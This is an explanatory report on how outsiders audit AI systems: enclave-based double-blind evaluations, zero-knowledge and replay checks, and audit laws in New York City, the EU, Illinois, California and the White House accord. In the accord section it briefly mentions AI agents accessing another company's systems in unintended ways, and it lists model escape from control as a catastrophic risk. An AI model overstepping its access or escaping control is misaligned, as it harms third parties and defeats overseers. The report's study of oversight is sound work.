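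Secure enclaves can keep the questions secret too. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a computer whose contents the computer's owner cannot read. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two guarantees that such hardware can give. Confidentiality keeps the data and the program hidden, while integrity ensures that the promised program is the one that ran. For integrity, the hardware signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the code inside.

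These guarantees were meant to protect one customer from an untrustworthy cloud provider, but an audit involves two customers who distrust each other. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a technical report by Andrew Trask of the nonprofit OpenMined and 29 co-authors, describes how to adapt the guarantees to audits. Two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their fortunes can agree on a short public program, let the enclave run it, and receive only the answer. This stops working when each side has to bring secret code as well as secret data. In an audit, the company will not show the software that runs its model, and the auditor may not want to show how she grades the replies.

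As MINT Research explains, the solution is to break each side's code into very small pieces and let the owner black out the sensitive ones. A blacked-out piece may call only functions from an approved list, none of which can access the network. The auditor can then approve code she cannot read, because she knows it cannot leak her questions. The enclave runs only after both sides have approved everything and agreed on who receives the results.

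### The AVERI pilot

A first trial in 2024 involved Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the trial used only public material, including the 2019 model GPT-2, so neither side risked revealing a real secret.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners announced that outsiders had tested Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in an enclave. AVERI, an auditing research institute, used unreleased questions from AILuminate, a set of safety tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could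 not see their questions. OpenMined adds that Google could not see the model's replies either. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the replies to its questions, then gave Google a confidential report.

The pilot is good evidence that the method works on a real product with little extra computing. The slowdown is under 5% according to the technical report, although that figure comes from NVIDIA's measurements of its chip and not from the pilot. Most of the expense was in legal agreements and code review. But the pilot fell short of its design in two respects. Rewriting all of Google's software so that AVERI could inspect or restrict it was too big a job, so AVERI accepted that some proprietary code would run without either check. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestations, and outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matched the published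 design. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google to some extent about what the enclave was supposed to verify.

Nobody published a score, so the public learned that a secret test is possible but not how safe the model is. AVERI says it took no payment for the work, but it accepts computing credits from several AI companies, including Google DeepMind.

The model was also small enough to fit on one chip. Brundage and colleagues had written in January that enclave tests would have to become much more efficient before they suited the most capable models. The low overhead is encouraging, but those models run on many chips, and the pilot's organisers say their next goal is encrypted clusters.

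### What an auditor still has to trust

Every way of checking a secret model requires the auditor to rely on someone. The table includes replay, a method that takes fewer resources, for cases where the auditor is allowed to see the model but the company might not have trained it as agreed.

| Arrangement | What stays secret | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary access through the company's interface | The model | The company's promise not to keep or use her questions, and that it connected her to the right model |
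| Zero-knowledge proof | The model | The mathematics, the proof software, and the independence of the test data |
| Secure enclave | The model and her questions | The chip maker, whoever verifies the attestations, and any code she could not inspect |
| Replay of sampled training steps | Nothing from the auditor | That her sample includes a step where the company cheated |

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, give the odds for replay. The company seals a record of each training step, and the auditor then picks steps at random and repeats them. If *k* of N steps are false and she checks *s* of them, her chance of picking at least one false step is:

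P = 1 − C(N − *k*, *s*) / C(N, *s*)

Here C(N, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* steps from N. If she checked ten of 200 steps, she would catch a single false step 5% of the time and at least one of ten false steps 41% of the time. Xia and colleagues note that, as with hashed logs, a sealed record can still be false.

Enclaves depend on hardware from a few makers, mainly Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, and on the services around it. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports a recent experiment in which a security researcher planted fake secrets in requests to AI providers and waited to see whether anyone used them. Afterwards, a large marketplace for AI models disconnected three providers, apparently including one that runs models only in enclaves. This suggests that auditors should check a provider's claim to use enclaves, though it does not show that anyone broke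 into one, since a secret could also leak from the surrounding software. Miller describes public logs of attestations that would let an auditor find out later which code ran on a given day. Such logs could also help connect an audit to the service that customers use, with much less computation than a separate proof for every reply.

### When the property is the wrong one

All these methods check whether a program produced a result correctly. Allen and colleagues point out that a decision begins earlier, when somebody turns a human intention into a program, and people may have reason to distrust that step too. No proof about the program can show whether it captures that intention.

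A poor choice of property is also harder to notice when the model is secret. An auditor who has the weights can follow a hunch, try another measure or find a fault that nobody had thought of. With a zero-knowledge proof, she learns only about the property she chose. A proof about approval rates, for example, does not cover wrongful rejections. She can reduce this risk by asking for several proofs about the same commitment, each for a different measure, with fresh data whenever the lender has seen the old, but she still has to think of the measures.

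Secret tests have the same limit. MLCommons cautions that a good result on AILuminate does not mean a model is safe, only that the test found no critical weaknesses. A company could prove in zero knowledge that its care robot waits one minute after every refusal before it calls for help, and the proof would still be valid if the people who live with the robot had wanted it to wait four minutes.

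## Laws and certification schemes that give outsiders access

A company that can refuse an audit can also choose which property to prove, and to whom. A law can remove that choice by requiring the company to give an examiner access or to publish an examiner's findings. How much such a law helps depends on who may inspect, what they may see, which standard they apply, and what happens to a company that fails.

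### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or screens job candidates. An independent auditor must examine the tool no more than a year before the employer uses it. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Nobody may audit a tool they helped build or use, or a company in which they have a financial interest.

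The auditor has to calculate only the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. She calculates it by sex, by ethnicity and by combinations of the two. The law does not require comparisons by age or disability, and she may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, meaning the two groups' rates are equal. But if the 100 highest scorers are 90 men and 10 women, and the recruiter interviews only those 100, women get interviews at one ninth the rate of men.

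The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although a rejected candidate might cite the figure in a discrimination case. The city fines employers only for skipping the audit, the summary or the notice. The maximum fine is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Nobody can tell how many of the other employers broke the law. Under New York City's rules, the law covers a tool only if its output is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides other conclusions, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool is covered. An employer that expects a bad ratio therefore has a motive to decide that its software merely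 assists its recruiters, so the published ratios are probably better than the average tool's.

Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law and found that auditors also struggled to get data from employers and from the vendors that make the tools. The law puts its duties on employers, but a vendor often holds the data, and the auditor has no power to demand it.

The city did little to find offenders. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it reviewed, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

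This record is mainly evidence against one design for compulsory audits, though opponents of such audits can fairly cite it. The city let employers decide whether the law applied to them, gave auditors no right to data and waited for complaints from candidates who had little way of knowing of a problem. A law without those weaknesses might do better, even if it used the same ratio.

### What European regulators may see

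The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives examiners much stronger powers. Its high-risk category covers AI used for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring or law enforcement, as well as AI safety components of certain regulated products. Developers of these systems must manage risks, keep logs, arrange human oversight and examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination.

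The Act leaves developers to check most of this themselves before a system goes on sale. The developer of a hiring or credit tool assesses its own system and declares that it conforms. A notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products, examines some biometric systems, as well as products such as medical devices that already needed outside assessment. A care robot would therefore need a notified body's assessment only if another product law already required it.

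A notified body that examines a system gets full access to the training and test data, and it can demand more evidence or run its own tests. If these are not enough, it can request the trained model, including its parameters. It can refuse the certificate that the developer needs to sell the product.

National regulators have similar powers over systems already on the market. The Act lets them see the documentation and data, which is outside-the-box access. They can also obtain the source code, which is white-box access, but only if they need it to judge conformity and have exhausted other ways of checking. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can obtain documentation too. If the documentation isn't enough to tell whether a system discriminates, they can ask the regulator to organise a technical test.

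A regulator can order a developer to correct, withdraw or recall a system. Breaking the high-risk rules can also bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

These duties have not started. EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them, partly because the technical standards were late. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. As of December 2026, a European regulator who suspects a hiring tool of bias still has to rely on older laws on discrimination and data protection.

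The missing standards matter because the Act requires developers to look for bias but doesn't specify which measure to use or how large a gap is acceptable. Two developers could examine the same data by different measures and both declare conformity. An equality commission with full access to a lender's data would also have to choose its own measure. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody could yet turn written standards into formal specifications that software can check, and that most standards offered little on autonomy.

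### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and software agents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model through an interface or to its source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

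A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers of the most capable models can comply with the Act. According to MINT Research, the auditing institute AVERI interprets the code as already requiring signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the full code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these commitments. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show its compliance by other means.

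A developer can skip the promised outside evaluation if it shows that its model is as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. The developer also initially decides what access is "adequate". The evaluators look for systemic risks such as help with weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, so they might never test whether the model ranks job applicants fairly.

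### Who checks the collision rule

Outsiders have examined cars before sale for decades. To sell a new type of car in the EU, a manufacturer needs approval from a national authority, such as Germany's federal motor authority. The authority relies on testing organisations called technical services, such as Germany's TÜV companies. The manufacturer usually chooses and pays the technical service.

Since 2022, an EU regulation has set out how examiners assess fully automated vehicles. At first it covered only small series of up to 1,500 vehicles of a type per year. The manufacturer submits a description of the driving system and evidence that it is safe. The examiners audit how the company manages safety, check whether its simulations are credible, and run tests on a track and on the road. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping, lets a manufacturer protect trade secrets by keeping its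 most confidential analyses at its own premises, as long as examiners can read them there.

The EU regulation includes a rule on unavoidable collisions much like Germany's. It forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics or prioritizing the lives of the vehicle's occupants over those of people outside it. The formula for the German rule would need little change to express the ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics.

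The regulation does not prescribe a specific test for the collision rule. Examiners test whether the car handles hazards such as another vehicle cutting in, but they do not have to stage the same unavoidable collision with different people in danger. They would probably check the rule by reading the manufacturer's account of how the system chooses a manoeuvre. If that account is wrong, the required tests are unlikely to reveal the error.

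Examiners could make better use of the access they already have. They could ask which details about pedestrians reach the part of the software that picks the manoeuvre. If it receives only positions, speeds and sizes, it cannot directly treat people differently by sex or ethnicity, although size could still stand in for age. Examiners could then rerun a simulated collision with a child in place of an adult and ask the manufacturer to explain any change of course. This would add little to their work, since they already assess the manufacturer's simulations.

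A check of the collision rule would miss a more common danger, which is that a car fails to detect a child. That car would still comply with the rule, because it made no calculation about the child's life. The detectors that missed 44% of children would matter far more to most families than a dilemma few cars will face.

A car that fails the examination cannot go on sale. If a fault emerges later, the authority can withdraw approval or order a recall, and the Commission can fine the manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. The EU introduced these fines, along with checks of cars already on the road, after the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Manufacturers chose and paid the technical services then, as they do now, and the laboratory tests did not expose the cheating.

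### Annual audits in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain that California and New York already imposed safety and transparency duties on large AI developers, but Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit.

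The duty applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make payment depend on the audit's result.

The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. The company can require her to read them on its premises and forbid notes and copies. The Act doesn't mention access to model weights or a right to run tests, so a company may argue that documents and interviews are enough.

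The auditor checks the company mainly against its own rules. Each company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the auditor reports whether it has substantially complied with that framework and the related disclosure duties. The Act limits the audit to the section that contains these duties, so the audit does not cover incident reports or whistleblower protection, which are in other sections. Levi and colleagues incorrectly describe it as covering the Act's obligations in general.

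A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. These kinds include help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack and a model's escape from control. The definition would not cover a model that gave thousands of women worse loan terms.

Still, the Act gives a company's promises legal force. A company that breaks its own framework, or misleads the public about following it, faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An auditor could hold the company to a precise commitment, such as never giving agents internet access during certain tests, so companies may write vague commitments instead. The penalties may also do little to deter violations, since $1 million is less than 0.2% of revenue for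 any company large enough to qualify.

The public gets a summary and a redacted version of the report within 30 days of the report's completion. The company makes the redactions, though it must describe and justify them as far as secrecy allows. The state's attorney general, who enforces the Act, also receives the redacted version. Unless the attorney general obtains the full report some other way, perhaps in a lawsuit, only the company and its auditor will have read it.

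### California and Virginia begin with the auditors

Illinois created a demand for auditors without deciding in detail who is qualified. California did roughly the opposite in two laws that its governor approved on 9 September 2026. The enacted text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI. The agency must consider the auditors' technical skill, conflicts of interest and independence, and create a procedure for suspending those that don't meet the criteria.

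Developers do not have to hire an auditor. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. An earlier draft would have had a new commission publish minimum and advanced standards for AI systems, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The enacted law includes neither the commission nor the standards. It does give companies one reason to volunteer, because a court may consider an audit as relevant, though not decisive, evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system.

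The companion law governs auditors' conduct and requires the state to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit without registering. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could join the company soon after signing a favourable report.

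So far, Virginia has only directed a legislative commission, through HB 797, to study how the state could license auditors, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supports such laws. A licensing bill could follow in early 2027.

The first Illinois audits could begin on the day California's criteria are due, a year before California's registry opens. Developers will therefore choose auditors in 2028 before any state has much experience judging them. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, regards California's laws as groundwork for future audit requirements and expects 2027 to be the year of the AI audit (MLex, 2026).

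### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA signed a two-page accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of controls. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator assesses it independently, and a board committee oversees them all. Among other things, the controls should stop models from accessing technical systems in unintended ways, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

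The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that in December the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order is also odd, since a company may hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor will apply.

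The accord also does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could both keep this promise with assessments of very different rigour. She runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but her criticism is sound. A company could choose a narrow scope, hire a firm that had helped to design its controls, and still claim to have complied.

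A company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. A company that never names an auditor may still be embarrassed by its public promise, but the public cannot judge an audit whose scope and findings stay private.

Trump also signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity in June. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order asks for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Bills pending in Congress would go further. One would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, and a draft of another would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Neither had become law by early December 2026.

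### Which failures the schemes would catch

The schemes cover such different things that a system could satisfy one and still fail seriously in a way that only another addresses. The table applies them to four failures. It leaves out California and Virginia, whose new laws do not require any developer to undergo an audit.

| Scheme | A hiring tool favours men | A care robot ignores refusals | A car weighs lives by age | An agent breaks into another company |
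|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | The published ratio may reveal it | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | From December 2027, the developer must look for bias and regulators can check | Covered only if the robot's AI is high-risk | Left mainly to vehicle law | The Commission can evaluate the model behind the agent |
| EU vehicle approval | Not covered | Not covered | Forbidden, but with no prescribed test | Not covered |
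| Illinois, from 2028 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | The auditor checks whether the company followed its own plan for catastrophic risks |
| White House accord | Not among the named risks | Not among the named risks | Not among the named risks | The auditor should assess the controls meant to prevent it |

These rules cover the care robot least, although it could leave someone lying on the floor. Its maker is probably too small for the Illinois law to apply, and general product-safety rules deal more with the risk of crushing or burning the user than with whether the robot respects a refusal. A buyer who wants someone to check how it handles refusals would have to require that in the contract.

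Only New York City's law specifies a formula and requires an auditor to apply it. The European collision rule is precise enough to formalise, but the regulation does not formalise it. The remaining schemes mostly assess whether a company has a process and follows it. Illinois does require developers to publish machine-readable summaries of their risk assessments, to make their claims easier to verify. A computer could find and compare those claims, but it could check them by proof only if the developer had also defined them exactly.

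Auditing a company's process can reveal dangers that a fixed ratio misses because nobody foresaw them when lawmakers chose it. For example, an auditor who examines how the company investigates warnings may discover that it ignored one. But a company can follow a careful process and still sell a biased product, so an audit would be more informative if it checked both the company's procedures and a few exactly stated properties of the product.

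### Whether audits should be compulsory

The main argument for making access mandatory is that a company that suspects a serious fault has the strongest motive to refuse a voluntary audit or narrow its scope. A mandate also keeps careful companies from bearing costs that their rivals avoid. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring expertise that internal teams lack.

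Opponents reply that auditors do not yet know how to do the job. At a hearing reported by Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the auditor registry premature and argued that, without objective standards, it would encourage audits of questionable quality and breed distrust. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which is much more supportive of outside assessment, also acknowledges that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend.

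This objection is stronger for some properties than for others. Nobody can reliably certify that a model has no hidden objective, so a law requiring such certificates would produce worthless ones. But auditors can already measure the gap between two groups' approval rates, check whether a log contains an unauthorised payment, and confirm that a company ran the tests it promised. A legislature could require those checks now and add others as methods improve.

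At the same hearing, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition compared AI audits with audited financial statements, which he thinks businesses could not work without. The history of financial auditing suggests that rules need not wait for mature standards, but it also shows that early audits can reassure investors about things nobody has checked. American securities laws led public companies to have their accounts audited from the 1930s, but accountants did not formally adopt general auditing standards until the late 1940s. In between, a scandal broke at the drug company McKesson & Robbins, whose auditors had approved accounts that listed millions of dollars' worth of inventory without checking that it existed. Auditors began counting inventory afterwards.

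Cost is a better reason to limit a mandate than to reject it. The lowest assurance level proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* would cost $300,000 to $600,000. That is about 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company the Illinois law covers, but 10% to 20% for a robot maker with sales of $3 million. Desai warns that small firms that cannot afford assessments will go without them. For a small maker, a short list of staged tests, such as a fall followed by a refusal, would be more proportionate than a review of the whole company.

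Lawmakers would also have to decide who selects the auditor. Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, has suggested a rule that companies "can pay but not select" their auditors, according to MINT Research. The trial in Gujarat gives this idea some support, since auditors there reported more honestly when they were assigned at random and paid from a common pool. Yet New York City's employers, Europe's car makers, the developers covered by the Illinois law and the signatories of the White House accord can still choose their own auditors.
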